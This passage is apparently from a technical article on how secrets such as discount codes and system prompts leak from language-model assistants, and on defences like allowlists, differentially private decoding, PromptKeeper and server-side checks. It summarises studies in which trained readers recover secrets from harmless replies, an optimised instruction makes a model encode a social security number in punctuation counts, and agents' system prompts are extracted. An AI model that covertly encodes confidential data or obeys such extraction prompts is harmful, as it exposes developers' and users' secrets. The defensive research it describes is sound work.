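She must keep the same decoys for as long as she keeps the code. If she drew a new set of about 1,000 every day, the code would appear every day, but after four days only about one decoy would have appeared every day too.

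The mask blocks fewer useful answers if the secret has a format that the assistant rarely needs. If the discount code were a random string of 16 letters and digits, the mask could forbid every unbroken string of that kind. The assistant would be unable to write some tracking numbers and web links, but it could still write dates and prices.

No such choice is available for the three paragraphs of instructions. They are ordinary English, so a rule that would be the same whatever instructions the developer had written would have to forbid most ordinary English. Fairoze and colleagues see a similar limit for training. A developer could train a model to write a secret short number exactly as often as any other possible value, but nobody knows the full set of alternatives that the model would have to treat alike when the secret is in natural language.

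If the mask is the same for every discount code, the mask itself reveals nothing about the code. But the model's choice among the permitted answers can still depend on the code, and so reveal information about it.

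## How much can leak through outputs that are all permitted?

An allowlist, the reverse of a blocklist, permits only a stated set of outputs. If the shop's assistant may only answer "Yes" or "No", it can't output a translation or encoding of 4831, but its choice between the two words can still depend on the code. The allowlist only limits how much each answer can reveal.

### Counting the possible answers

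Let k be the number of outcomes of one call that the caller can tell apart. He makes n calls and may choose each one after seeing the previous results. The results of all n calls together form a record, and there are at most kⁿ different records. Suppose there are N equally likely codes, and write g(r) for the code he guesses after seeing record r. His chance of being right is

P(correct) = (1/N) · Σ P(r | code = g(r)) ≤ kⁿ/N,

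where the sum runs over all records. It has at most kⁿ terms, and each term is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. A blind guess is right with probability 1/N, so the calls multiply his chance by at most kⁿ, whatever he asks and however the model answers. The table shows the resulting limits for yes/no answers (k = 2), for the shop's code and for a random 128-bit key, a common length in cryptography.

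| Answers | Chance of guessing the four-digit code, at most | Chance of guessing the 128-bit key, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2¹²⁸ |
| 5 | 32 in 10,000 | 1 in 2¹²³ |
| 13 | 8,192 in 10,000 | 1 in 2¹¹⁵ |
| 14 | no limit | 1 in 2¹¹⁴ |
| 100 | no limit | 1 in 2²⁸ (about 270 million) |
| 128 | no limit | no limit |

After 14 answers, the formula gives 16,384/10,000 for the shop's code. This is greater than 1, so the bound no longer limits the probability. A model that answered well-chosen questions truthfully would reach the limits in the table exactly, so nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the model.

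The shop's risk can be higher than the table suggests. A caller who can try ten codes at the checkout has up to ten times the chance of finding the right one, or up to 320 in 10,000 after five answers. Some codes may also be more likely than others. If the developer probably picked a memorable number, and the caller's best blind guess has a 5% chance of being right, multiplying by 32 gives more than 100%, so the calculation no longer puts any limit on the caller's chance.

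### Average leakage and worst-case leakage

Often an answer depends on the secret only slightly. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define a measure that takes this into account. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing an output can raise the chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret. That includes the secret itself, its first digit, or whether a system prompt mentions a competitor. They prove that for a finite number of secrets s and outputs y, the factor is

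Σ max P(y | s),

where the sum runs over the outputs and the maximum over the possible secrets. The formula doesn't use the probabilities of the secrets, so the developer needn't know which codes the caller considers likely.

Suppose the assistant says "Yes" with probability 0.40 for codes that begin with 0 to 5 and with probability 0.60 for the rest. The largest probability is 0.60 for both "Yes" and "No", so the factor is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.2, or 0.26 bits. If every answer had a factor of at most 1.2, five answers would raise the chance of guessing the code from 1 in 10,000 to at most 2.5 in 10,000, compared with 32 in 10,000 in the table. At 51 answers, the bound would exceed 100% and become useless. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) proves that the bits add up in this way even when each question depends on the earlier answers.

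To use the smaller factor, though, the developer would have to know the model's probabilities for all 10,000 codes and every question a caller might ask. She can count the entries on her allowlist, but she has no practical way to find out those probabilities.

Other work measures leakage by mutual information, the average number of bits an output reveals about the secret. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) argues that if each answer leaks ℓ bits on average, a caller needs at least H/ℓ queries to learn a secret of H bits. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) uses a related formula and reports that real attacks on seven models needed a number of queries roughly inversely proportional to the leakage per query.

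These formulas are useful for estimating an attacker's effort, but an average can hide a serious risk. Issa and colleagues take an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith that shows this. For a 128-bit key, it compares two systems:

- The first reveals the whole key if the key belongs to a certain eighth of all keys, and otherwise reveals only that it doesn't.
- The second always reveals 17 bits of the key and nothing else.

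Measured by mutual information, the first system leaks slightly less than the second, about 16.2 bits compared with 17. But a caller has at least a one in eight chance of guessing the first system's key, and only a 1 in 2¹¹¹ chance of guessing the second's. Maximal leakage ranks them correctly, at about 125 bits for the first and 17 for the second. A developer who wants a guarantee against a single lucky answer needs this worst-case measure.

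### Everything the caller can observe

The number k is how many outcomes the caller can tell apart, including those that differ in something other than the text of the answer. An assistant that answers "Yes" or "No" may also refuse, and the software around it may return an error, which makes four outcomes. If the caller can also tell whether each one came quickly or slowly, there are eight.

| What the caller can distinguish | k | Calls after which the bound on the four-digit code is useless |
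|---|---|---|
| Yes, No | 2 | 14 |
| Yes, No, refusal, error | 4 | 7 |
| The same four, each fast or slow | 8 | 5 |
| The same four, each with one of ten response times | 40 | 3 |

Timing has long been a source of leaks. Issa and colleagues cite an attack on SSH, a program for controlling remote computers, that used the intervals between keystrokes to cut the number of candidate passwords by a factor of at least 250. They also compare two remedies, one that delays each data packet by a random amount and one that collects packets and sends them at fixed intervals. In their model, longer intervals can make the second method's leakage as small as desired. In their worked example, random delays leak more for the same average wait. For the shop, this suggests delivering each answer a fixed time after the request, such as two seconds, instead of adding a random pause. An answer that isn't ready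 in time would still count as a separate outcome.

Some interfaces return the model's token probabilities along with the text, which can completely undo the effect of a short allowlist. If the answer is always "Yes" or "No" but comes with the probability of "Yes" to three decimal places, the caller can distinguish about 1,000 outcomes. He can also tell a probability of 0.40 from one of 0.60 in one call, instead of estimating it from about a hundred answers. *Bits Leaked per Query* estimates that showing the caller token probabilities or the model's reasoning adds about half a bit of leakage per query.

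### Who decides how many answers there are

One free-text field makes the bound useless. A name field that accepts 30 lower-case letters has 26³⁰ possible values, or about 141 bits, which is enough for an entire 128-bit key. A four-digit field can hold the whole discount code. Restricting all the other fields to "Yes" or "No" doesn't help, because the numbers of possible values multiply. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes an assistant that disclosed its system prompt through another field it could write to, even though its chat replies were all fixed templates.

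A caller who supplies the schema also chooses k. OpenAI limits a schema to 1,000 options across all its fixed lists, but this doesn't help much, because two calls with 1,000 options each can distinguish a million cases, a hundred times the number of codes.

A short list of outputs that the developer controls limits how much each call can leak. Suppose her assistant handles order enquiries and can only choose among eight prepared messages, such as "Your order is on its way" and "A colleague will contact you". If the application replaces refusals and errors with one of the eight and keeps the response time constant, each call reveals at most three bits, however the request is worded.

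Even this guarantee runs out quickly. To keep the chance of guessing a 128-bit key below about one in a million, the developer can permit at most 36 calls, because they can leak 3 × 36 = 108 bits, leaving 20. The 36 calls must include those of everyone who might cooperate, for as long as the key is valid, so a limit per account isn't enough if a caller can open several accounts. For the four-digit code, the bound becomes useless at the fifth call. The developer can restart the count by changing the secret, but not by rewording the eight messages.

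The bound assumes the worst case, in which the model uses every available answer to transmit the secret as efficiently as possible. Models do not normally do that, so actual leakage could be far below the bound. The evidence on how far below comes mainly from experiments in which the model could write freely.

### Secret numbers in ordinary answers

All eight models refused direct requests for a secret number, but Fairoze and colleagues trained reader models that could often recover it from replies to harmless requests. For each model and secret length, they generated 1,000 random secrets and collected ten answers per secret to each of 18 standard requests. They tested the readers on secrets that were not used in training.

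Shorter secrets leaked more. A reader identified a one-digit secret every time on six of the eight models, compared with 10% by chance. The reader got both digits of a two-digit secret right every time on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1% by chance. All the two-digit test values also occurred in the training data, but an attacker could arrange the same overlap, since there are only a hundred possible values. With eight-digit secrets, the best result was on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the reader recovered 41% of the individual digits. The first digit was much easier to recover than the others.

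The 82% success rate for four-digit secrets on Opus came from a method that recovers one digit at a time. The attacker asks for a hundred random four-digit numbers, and the reader uses them to predict the first digit of the secret. The attacker then asks for numbers that begin with that digit, so that the reader can predict the second, and so on. The standard requests had a 44% success rate on both Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The digit-by-digit method nearly doubled that rate on Opus but lowered it to 23% on Gemini.

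The attack on the shop's assistant would need only a few requests, but training the readers beforehand took 200,000 queries to the public model. Fairoze and colleagues put the cost of those queries at about $5,000 for Opus. An attacker can then use one reader against every application that uses the same model. A list of a hundred four-digit numbers has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values, so the counting bound doesn't usefully limit what the list could reveal.

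When the secret was a two-digit number, no model detectably leaked it in response to open-ended requests, such as for a recipe with exact measurements, invented sports statistics or a quiz with numerical answers.

A further experiment found that ordinary prose can leak a secret too. Fairoze and colleagues took 178 real messages from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, gave six models a one-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the answers before analysing them. A reader that used numerical summaries of the text's meaning still identified the secret 61% of the time on Opus, compared with 10% by chance. The accuracy of a reader that used only the answer's length ranged from 26% on GPT-5.4 nano to 71% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When the researchers trained the same readers with the secrets shuffled, none did significantly better than chance. The test was small, with 80 cases per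 model and only ten possible secrets, but it shows why the count of outcomes should include answer length.

A secret in words is harder to study because there is no short list of alternatives. The closest experiment used personal facts about a user, such as a health condition or a financial event. A reader model was given an ordinary text by Opus, such as an email, and had to classify whether a given fact had been in Opus's input. It classified the fact as present 64% of the time when it was there and about 32% of the time when it wasn't. The signal is real but weak, and it comes from 15 facts about one user.

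A caller who can give the model instructions can also make it leak information deliberately. Fairoze and colleagues also tested personal assistants that had a nine-digit US social security number in their files. Neither Opus nor Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed it in about 350 direct requests each. The researchers then used an optimised instruction that made the model encode each digit as the number of times a punctuation mark appeared. They recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials on Opus and 29 of 70 on Gemini. Opus also wrote the number out in 69 of the 70 trials, so a blocklist would have caught those answers. Gemini never wrote it out, so its answers would have passed the blocklist.

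### Secret words in stories

The stories collected by Holtzman and West also carried signals too weak to let a reader name the secret word. The researchers detected these with the test described earlier, in which a reader matches a word to one of two stories and guessing is right 50% of the time. The readers were language models with no special training, and by default each model read its own stories.

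| Writer | Correct choice between two stories (%) | Exact word named (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 64 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 1 |

GPT-5.4's result is significantly below chance, so its stories did depend on the word, but in a way that misled the reader. Models could also identify the word from each other's stories. Opus chose the correct word for 87% of DeepSeek's stories, more often than DeepSeek itself did, so the results can't be explained only by models recognising their own habits.

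In Holtzman and West's tests, telling the model to keep the word secret reduced leakage from Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet by 20 to 27 percentage points, but with Opus the reader was right 78% of the time with or without the instruction. In another test, they told the models to concentrate on a second, unrelated word. For Llama, the reader's accuracy on the real secret fell to 51%, and its accuracy on the second word rose to 71%. A decoy may therefore be useful when the secret is a single word, though nobody has tested it on a realistic system prompt.

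The leakage disappeared in several cases. Readers scored between 46% and 55% on short jokes. Five-paragraph essays were almost as long as the stories, but only Llama's leaked clearly, with readers scoring 71%. Scores for the other four models tested were close to chance. In stories, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while readers scored 84% on the 70-billion-parameter model.

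The essays suggest that the secret can influence the text less when the form is rigid, and the jokes illustrate the counting bound. Opus told only two different jokes for the 15 secret words. Two outcomes can at most double the chance of guessing the word, from 1 in 15 to 2 in 15, whatever determines which joke the model tells. But nothing forces Opus to keep to two jokes, so the developer can't rely on this limit without enforcing it, for example with an allowlist of two entries.

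### Reconstructing a system prompt from its effects

In 2024, John Morris and colleagues showed how to reconstruct a model's hidden input from its outputs. Such methods typically require token probabilities or other internal data, according to Fairoze and colleagues. Also in 2024, Collin Zhang, Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov published output2prompt, which works from a service's ordinary text answers to a fixed set of questions.

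Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested how well such methods work when the prompt is long and the caller sees only part of the output. They used GPT-4o as a chatbot with 150 system prompts, ranging from about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. They also attacked six agents that operate a phone, a web browser or a computer by looking at the screen. An outsider sees only an agent's actions, such as clicking and typing, and not its reasoning.

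The main measure was the share of the prompt's important keywords, such as tool names and specific rules, that each method recovered. On the chatbot, output2prompt recovered less than 1% on average, the best older method 20%, and the researchers' own method 31%. Their method starts from a template of what a system prompt usually contains and repeatedly adjusts its requests to fill the gaps.

Hiding the text made the agents much harder to attack with the older methods. Across five methods and six agents, 24 of the 30 results were zero keywords recovered. The new method recovered between 4% and 77% of the keywords, depending on the agent. Each agent has its own system prompt, so these results are more like six separate cases than a measurement of agents in general. A high score on the study's other measure, overall similarity in meaning, is poor evidence that anyone has recovered a particular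 prompt, because methods that recovered no keywords still scored between 53% and 74%.

Restricting an agent to a few kinds of action still leaves an enormous number of possible outputs if one of those actions is typing, which accepts any text. The researchers put their requests on a web page that the agent read, and the agent typed its answers. An agent that could only press one of four buttons would reveal at most two bits per press, plus any information in its timing.

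Even an incomplete reconstruction might help an attacker. When Li and colleagues added the recovered text to an attempt to take over the chatbot, the success rate rose from 13% to 77%. Most of this increase probably came from the wording of the attempt, which they also changed. The rate still rose to 41% when they used the text from output2prompt, which contained almost none of the right keywords.

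In a separate test on chatbots, an instruction not to disclose the prompt reduced the new method's keyword recovery from 50% to 15%. Nobody had adapted the attacks to that instruction, and adapted attacks may recover more.

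## Can the decoder limit how far the secret influences the answer?

The decoder can limit how much the secret changes the probability of each answer. Unlike an allowlist, which limits how many different answers the caller can receive, this works even when the assistant writes freely. Suppose the shop's provider runs the model twice, once with the real system prompt and once with a copy in which a placeholder replaces 4831. If each possible answer has almost the same probability in both runs, a caller who sees the answer learns almost nothing about the code.

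### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy makes "almost equally likely" precise. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for databases, where the comparison is between the data with and without one person's record. Applied to the shop, its strictest form requires that for every set S of answers,

Pr(answer in S | real prompt) ≤ e^ε · Pr(answer in S | placeholder),

and that the same holds with the two prompts exchanged. With ε = 0.05, no answer can be more than about 5% likelier in one case than in the other. With ε = 0 for every code, the system has noninterference. A looser form, called (ε, δ), adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, so a few answers may break the ratio.

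If the bound holds for all 10,000 codes, a caller's chance of guessing the right one, averaged over the codes, is at most e^ε/10,000, whatever method he uses. When the code is 4831, he guesses 4831 at most e^ε times as often as he would if the model had seen only the placeholder, and the same is true of every other code. In the placeholder case, his probabilities of guessing each code add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/10,000. In the looser form of the bound, his chance is at most e^ε/10,000 + δ.

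The bound also holds whatever the caller does with the answer. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DP-MIND*, state the theorem that a computation using only the protected output, with no other access to the secret, satisfies the same bound. The bound therefore holds whether the answer is in Finnish or in code, and however good the caller's reader model is. The readers that Fairoze and colleagues trained worked under differently worded confidentiality instructions without retraining, but such a bound would still limit what they could recover.

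The bound also limits avoidance, because it applies to decreases in probability as well as increases. With ε = 0.05, an assistant listing random numbers must write 4831 at least 95% as often as it would with the placeholder. A blocklist, which reduces that frequency to zero, violates the bound for every ε.

### Mixing in random tokens

An early way to enforce such a bound at the decoder came from Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*. Their method, DP-decoding, mixes the model's probabilities q with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has |V| tokens, the new probability of token v is

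q′(v) = λ · q(v) + (1 − λ)/|V|,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Whatever the model computes, q′(v) now lies between (1 − λ)/|V| and λ + (1 − λ)/|V|. Dividing the largest possible value by the smallest gives the greatest possible ratio for one token, so for T tokens

ε = T · log((1 + (|V| − 1)λ)/(1 − λ)).

The method is simple, but it makes the text unusable long before the bound is tight enough to be useful. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a limit of 0.05 per token requires λ to be about 0.0000004, so nearly every token would be random. Majmudar and colleagues tested much weaker settings on a model with 2 billion parameters that filled in missing words. They called the model unusable at ε ≤ 50, yet even ε = 50 gives a bound of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is practically no guarantee.

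They wanted to protect training data, and *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has established a precise guarantee for the model's input. But the argument from the largest and smallest values doesn't depend on why the model's probabilities changed, so it should give the same weak bound for a system prompt.

### Mixing two runs of the model

DP-Fusion replaces the random tokens with the model's own predictions when it hasn't seen the secret. For a single secret, it works as follows:

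1. The developer marks the secret, and a program makes a copy of the input with a placeholder of the same length.
2. The model computes two sets of probabilities for the next token, p_priv from the real input and p_pub from the copy.
3. The decoder finds the largest λ for which the mixture λ · p_priv + (1 − λ) · p_pub stays within a fixed distance of p_pub. The distance never falls as λ grows, so a simple search finds this value.
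4. The decoder draws a token from the mixture, adds it to both inputs and repeats the process.

If a customer asks about opening hours, the two runs should give nearly the same probabilities, so λ can be 1 and the answer is no worse. Suppose he asks for the code instead, and the model gives 4831 a probability of 0.9 with the real prompt and 0.0001 with the placeholder. Under a ratio limit of e^0.05, λ would be about 0.000006, and the probability of 4831 in the mixture would be 0.000105.

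But DP-Fusion does not limit the ratio for each token. It limits the Rényi divergence of order 2, defined as

D₂(P‖Q) = log Σ P(v)²/Q(v),

in both directions. This is a kind of average over tokens, so a single unlikely token can change much more. At a limit of 0.01, the strictest in the main experiments, λ in the example would be about 0.0011. The probability of 4831 would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000 in one step.

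Thareja and colleagues convert their limit into an (ε, δ) guarantee. For T tokens and m groups of secrets, each with a divergence limit of 2β, they give

ε = T · log((m − 1)/m + e^(4β)/m) + log(1/δ).

They set δ to 0.001, so the last term alone is 6.9. Even if β were almost zero, the formula would only limit the caller's chance of guessing the shop's code to about 10%. In their experiments, ε ranged from 16 to 66. Since e¹⁶ is about 9 million, the formal guarantee would put no limit on the chance of guessing a four-digit code.

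### What DP-Fusion achieved

The experiments tested a different task, in which Qwen 2.5 7B paraphrased documents containing personal data and an attacker tried to recover that data from the paraphrase. The attacker knew the method, the model's weights, and the whole document except for one type of data, such as the names, but could not see the token probabilities the model computed. He chose the missing data from five candidates, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

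The main dataset consisted of 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, in which people had marked eight types of personal data. The table includes DP-Prompt, an older method that limits the range of the model's scores before drawing a token. Perplexity measures how badly a method's probabilities predict the original document, and a perfect prediction scores 1.

| Method | Perplexity | Attack success (%) |
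|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.03 | 63 |
| Personal data removed beforehand | 1.46 | 28 |
| DP-decoding, λ = 0.1 | 14.15 | 16 |
| DP-decoding, λ = 0.9 | 3.96 | 66 |
| DP-Prompt, strongest readable setting tested | 8.44 | 29 |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 1.46 | 26 |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.10 | 1.43 | 29 |

("Readable" is generous for DP-Prompt, whose sample output at that setting soon turns into gibberish.)

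DP-Fusion is far better than the older decoding methods, but barely different from removing the data. A judge model preferred its paraphrases to paraphrases of the redacted documents 45% of the time at the stricter limit and 56% at the looser one. The lower attack success at the stricter limit is a difference of five attacks out of what appear to be 300, which could easily be chance.

The benefit was clearer on 181 medical case reports, where more than half the text was private. For these reports, Thareja and colleagues measured how similar each paraphrase was to the original and averaged the success of several attacks.

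| Method | Similarity | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Private text removed | 0.50 | 12 |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 0.50 | 8 |
| DP-Fusion, limit 5 | 0.63 | 12 |
| DP-Fusion, limit 10 | 0.83 | 17 |
| No protection | 0.84 | 69 |

At a limit of 10, DP-Fusion keeps nearly all the content, yet the attacks do worse than guessing. This is hard to interpret as safety, because an attack that is right 12% of the time, when guessing would be right 20% of the time, is probably using the evidence incorrectly, and a better one might succeed. With one group, the formula gives an ε of 20 per token at this setting, which is too weak a guarantee to rule that out.

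The guarantee also covers only marked text. When an automatic tagger marked the data in the court cases, attacks succeeded 38% of the time against DP-Fusion and 51% against redaction, because the tagger missed some of it. This is a smaller problem for the shop, whose developer knows where the code is.

Related methods mostly address other privacy problems. DP-MIND hides a text from the provider by adding noise to it before it leaves the user's computer, but the shop's provider needs to see the prompt. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, a 2026 proposal, mixes a public model with models trained on private text to protect that training data.

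Other methods average over many private texts so that each has little influence on the next token. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the general procedure. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) reduces the computation required by a factor of at least eight, partly by limiting only what each private text adds to the model's ordinary predictions. A shop can't use this averaging because it has only one system prompt.

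*Optimal Domain-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) criticises mixing with a fixed public distribution. If that distribution gives some tokens almost no probability, the mixture has to stay very close to it, and the text gets worse. The developer wants the mixture to stay that close when the private information is the digits 4831, but this also limits the influence of private information that would have made the answer more useful.

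### Adding up tokens and answers

If the provider enforces the strict ratio limit on every token, the limits still add up over the tokens the caller sees. At 0.05 per token, the total for a 200-token answer is 200 × 0.05 = 10. That allows a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so one answer could reveal the whole four-digit code. At 0.001 per token, the total is 0.2 and the factor is only 1.22, but after 100 such answers the total is 20.

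Simple addition assumes that every token points towards the same code as strongly as the limit allows. In 2010 Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a better bound for long sequences. If one accepts a small δ, the total for k tokens with limit ε each is at most

ε · √(2k · log(1/δ)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1).

The last column of the table uses this formula with δ set to one in a million.

| Limit per token | Answers of 200 tokens | Sum of limits | Factor | Factor with δ |
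|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 10 | 22,000 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 1,000 | 10⁴³⁴ | 10³⁸ |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 20 | 485 million | 2.1 |

So a limit of 0.001 per token is meaningful for a hundred answers, while 0.05 is too loose for anything but short answers. As with the bound of kⁿ on the number of possible records, the total must include the answers of everyone who might cooperate. The token that ends the answer also counts, so the bound covers the answer's length but not response times.

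### What a caller's schema does to the bound

A mask can weaken the guarantee if the decoder applies it after mixing. Let p(v) be the probability of token v with the code in the prompt and p₀(v) its probability with the placeholder, and suppose that neither is more than e^ε times the other. The mask divides them by Z and Z₀, the respective totals for the allowed tokens. The ratio of the new probabilities is

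q(v)/q₀(v) = [p(v)/p₀(v)] · [Z₀/Z].

The first bracket is at most e^ε by assumption. The second is too, because the same limit applies to every probability in the totals. The product can therefore reach e^(2ε).

In the following example, the limit before the mask is a factor of 2, and the caller's schema allows only two numbers.

| Token | p₀ | p | Ratio | q₀ | q | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
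| 4831 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 3.9 |
| 0000 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.99 |
| Sorry | 0.799 | 0.898 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The probability of 4831 doubled while the total probability of the allowed tokens almost halved, so the ratio nearly reached 4. The theorem about later computations doesn't rule this out, because the mask changes the probabilities before the decoder draws a token.

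The provider can avoid the loss by applying the mask before choosing λ. The decoder masks both runs with the caller's schema, rescales each run's probabilities to sum to 1, and then chooses λ so that the mixture it draws from has a ratio of at most e^ε. *InvisibleInk* similarly restricts the choice of tokens using only the run without private text, and Vinod and colleagues show that this restriction causes no additional privacy loss. The mask must not depend on the secret, however, so a blocklist containing 4831 would break the guarantee even if the decoder applied it first.

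The e^(2ε) limit holds only if every token's ratio is bounded. DP-Fusion bounds only an average, so the ratio for a rare token can be much larger, and a schema can rule out all but the rare tokens.

### Why instructions need more influence than a code

Limiting how far the three paragraphs of instructions can influence the answers also limits how useful the instructions are. Suppose the assistant recommends an unavailable kettle in 30% of its answers without the rule about stock, and in 1% with it. The rule reduces the share by a factor of 30, so ε for the whole answer has to be at least log 30 ≈ 3.4. If the provider instead capped ε at 0.2 for the whole answer, the share of bad recommendations could not fall below 0.30 · e^(−0.2), or about 25%, which would make the rule nearly useless.

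The discount code doesn't have this problem, because the provider can leave the instructions in both runs and replace only the digits. The limit then applies only to the effect of 4831 and doesn't weaken the rule about stock. The same works for a customer's phone number or any other record that most answers don't need. When an answer does need the record, the decoder limits legitimate use as strictly as leaks, so an assistant under a tight limit could not reliably write the discount code into an order.

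### Detecting a leak and answering again

*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2025) is designed to protect whole prompts without suppressing their influence on every token. The model first answers using the real prompt, and a statistical test checks whether the answer leaks it. If it does, the model answers again using a dummy prompt of the same form that contains only general instructions.

The test scores an answer by the average log-probability that the model assigns to its tokens when given the real prompt. In advance, Jiang and colleagues compute this score for answers written without the prompt and for answers that repeat the prompt in various languages, then fit a bell curve to each group's scores. A new answer passes if its score fits the first curve sufficiently better than the second. They set the threshold so that the test should wrongly pass 5% of leaking answers.

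PromptKeeper was tested on two open models with 79 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and 16 known extraction requests. The figures measure word overlap between the answer and the prompt on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, worst case | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 100 | 59 | 92 |
| PromptKeeper | 13 | 71 | 17 | 69 |
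| No system prompt at all | 13 | 30 | 16 | 30 |

On average, the attacker did hardly better than if there had been no prompt, but in the worst case much of a prompt got through. Jiang and colleagues consider the worst-case results consistent with the averages, but an attacker can repeat a request until a leaking answer gets through. If each leaking answer independently had a 5% chance of passing, twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

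The test might also miss a short code more easily than a whole prompt, because the score is an average over all tokens and a few digits in a long answer hardly change it.

The second answer is meant to hide that a leak occurred. To show why this matters, Jiang and colleagues gave an assistant a secret limit of 100 words per email and asked it to repeat sentences that stated various limits. A version designed to return nothing when it detected a leak did so only for limits near 100, which revealed the number. With the dummy prompt, the assistant repeated every sentence.

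The caller might still notice the switch because the response takes longer, and PromptKeeper's threat model doesn't cover timing. The provider could generate both answers every time and send one after a fixed delay, but this would double the work.

The content is harder to disguise, because the second answer doesn't follow the developer's instructions. A caller could ask the shop's assistant to recommend a kettle and repeat a guess at the code in the same message. If the assistant then recommended kettles that were out of stock, the caller would know the guess had triggered the test. Jiang and colleagues accept that the second answer may follow the prompt less closely, but they don't test whether a caller can use this to check guesses.

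For the discount code, the developer could use a dummy prompt that keeps all three paragraphs and omits only the digits. The two kinds of answer would then be much harder to tell apart. But if answers written without the code are good enough to send, the assistant could write all its answers that way, and the code would not leak.

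## What is gained by never showing the model the secret?

If the shop's assistant can answer well without knowing the discount code, the developer can move 4831 from the system prompt to a server. This achieves noninterference, the strictest of the three goals, for the code.

Let x be all the text the model reads, c the caller's settings, including any schema, and r the decoder's random choices. The answer is then M(x, c, r), where M is the model together with the software around it. If the code affects none of x, c, r and M, it can't affect the answer. This holds for any number of calls, even if the caller chooses each message and schema based on earlier answers, because those answers didn't depend on the code either.

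A caller can still supply a schema that permits only a four-digit number, and the assistant will then produce one. It might even be 4831, but it would be 4831 just as often if the real code were 7205. (The developer should draw the code with a random number generator. If she asked a language model to make one up, a caller could ask the same model for its favourites.)

This guarantee holds however well the provider trained the model and however an attacker words a prompt, but it depends on the developer knowing every route by which the code could reach the model or the caller.

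### What has to stay out of the context

A secret can also reach the model outside the system prompt. Many assistants use tools, and the model reads a description of each one. *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, a post by Auth0, which sells login software, warns about skill files, which hold instructions for particular tasks. A skill file's text enters the model's context when the agent uses the skill, so a password in the file is as exposed as one in the system prompt. If a tool needs a password or key, the application can add it after the model has written the request. The travel planner that leaked its mapping key could have worked this way, since the model only had to supply the start and destination.

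Keeping a secret out of the system prompt protects it only if the tools don't return it either. Suppose a tool looks up the shop's current offer and returns the whole database record, including the code, when the assistant needs only the expiry date. The code is then back in the context, and every attack on the original prompt applies again. The tool should return only the expiry date.

Error messages are easier to overlook. A failed database query may quote the value it was looking for, and many applications pass such errors to the model so it can correct its request. The developer can replace them with a fixed message and keep the details in a log that the model cannot read. Chat logs need the same care, because customers who have the code will type it into the chat. If the shop later uses old conversations as examples in the prompt, searches them for answers, or trains a model on them,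 one customer's code can reach another customer. The developer should also remove the blocklist, since it would still give the code away.

### Checking a code on the server

Customers still want to use their codes. In the redesigned shop, a customer types a code, the assistant passes it to a server, and the server returns "valid" or "invalid".

That reply depends on the secret, so strict noninterference no longer holds, but the caller learns very little from each check. With freely chosen yes/no questions, there could be 2ⁿ different records after n answers, and fourteen answers were enough to identify the code. Here the caller can only ask whether the code equals a particular number, and he stops at the first "valid", so there are only n + 1 possible records, one for success at each of the n checks and one for no success. By the same counting argument as before, his chance of naming the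 code is at most (n + 1)/10,000, or 15 in 10,000 after fourteen checks.

This holds only if the server accepts nothing but complete codes and reveals only whether each one is right. If it also accepted "48*" as a search for all codes beginning with 48, the caller could narrow the candidates much faster. If it reported which digits were right, he would need at most ten guesses per digit, or 40 in all. A program that compares the digits in order and stops at the first wrong one can reveal the same information through its response time.

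Even a strict server must limit attempts, because a caller with unlimited guesses would eventually find the right code. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from a security-training company, recommends rate limits against this kind of guessing. The server should count checks, not chat messages, because a caller can ask the assistant to try a thousand codes in one message. An instruction in the prompt to allow only three attempts would not be enough, since the model might not follow it.

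If each account allows three guesses at a four-digit code, the chance of finding it from one account is 3 in 10,000. But someone with 1,000 accounts can try 3,000 different codes, which gives them a 30% chance. A limit on total attempts across all customers would prevent this, but an attacker could then use up everyone's attempts. It is better to use a code that is too long to guess. Someone who made a million checks per second for a hundred years would have less than a one in ten trillion chance of finding a random code of 16 letters and digits. The shop could also give each customer a personal code that works only with that customer's account. This restriction matters because if 500 four-digit codes worked for anyone, each guess would have a 5% chance of success.

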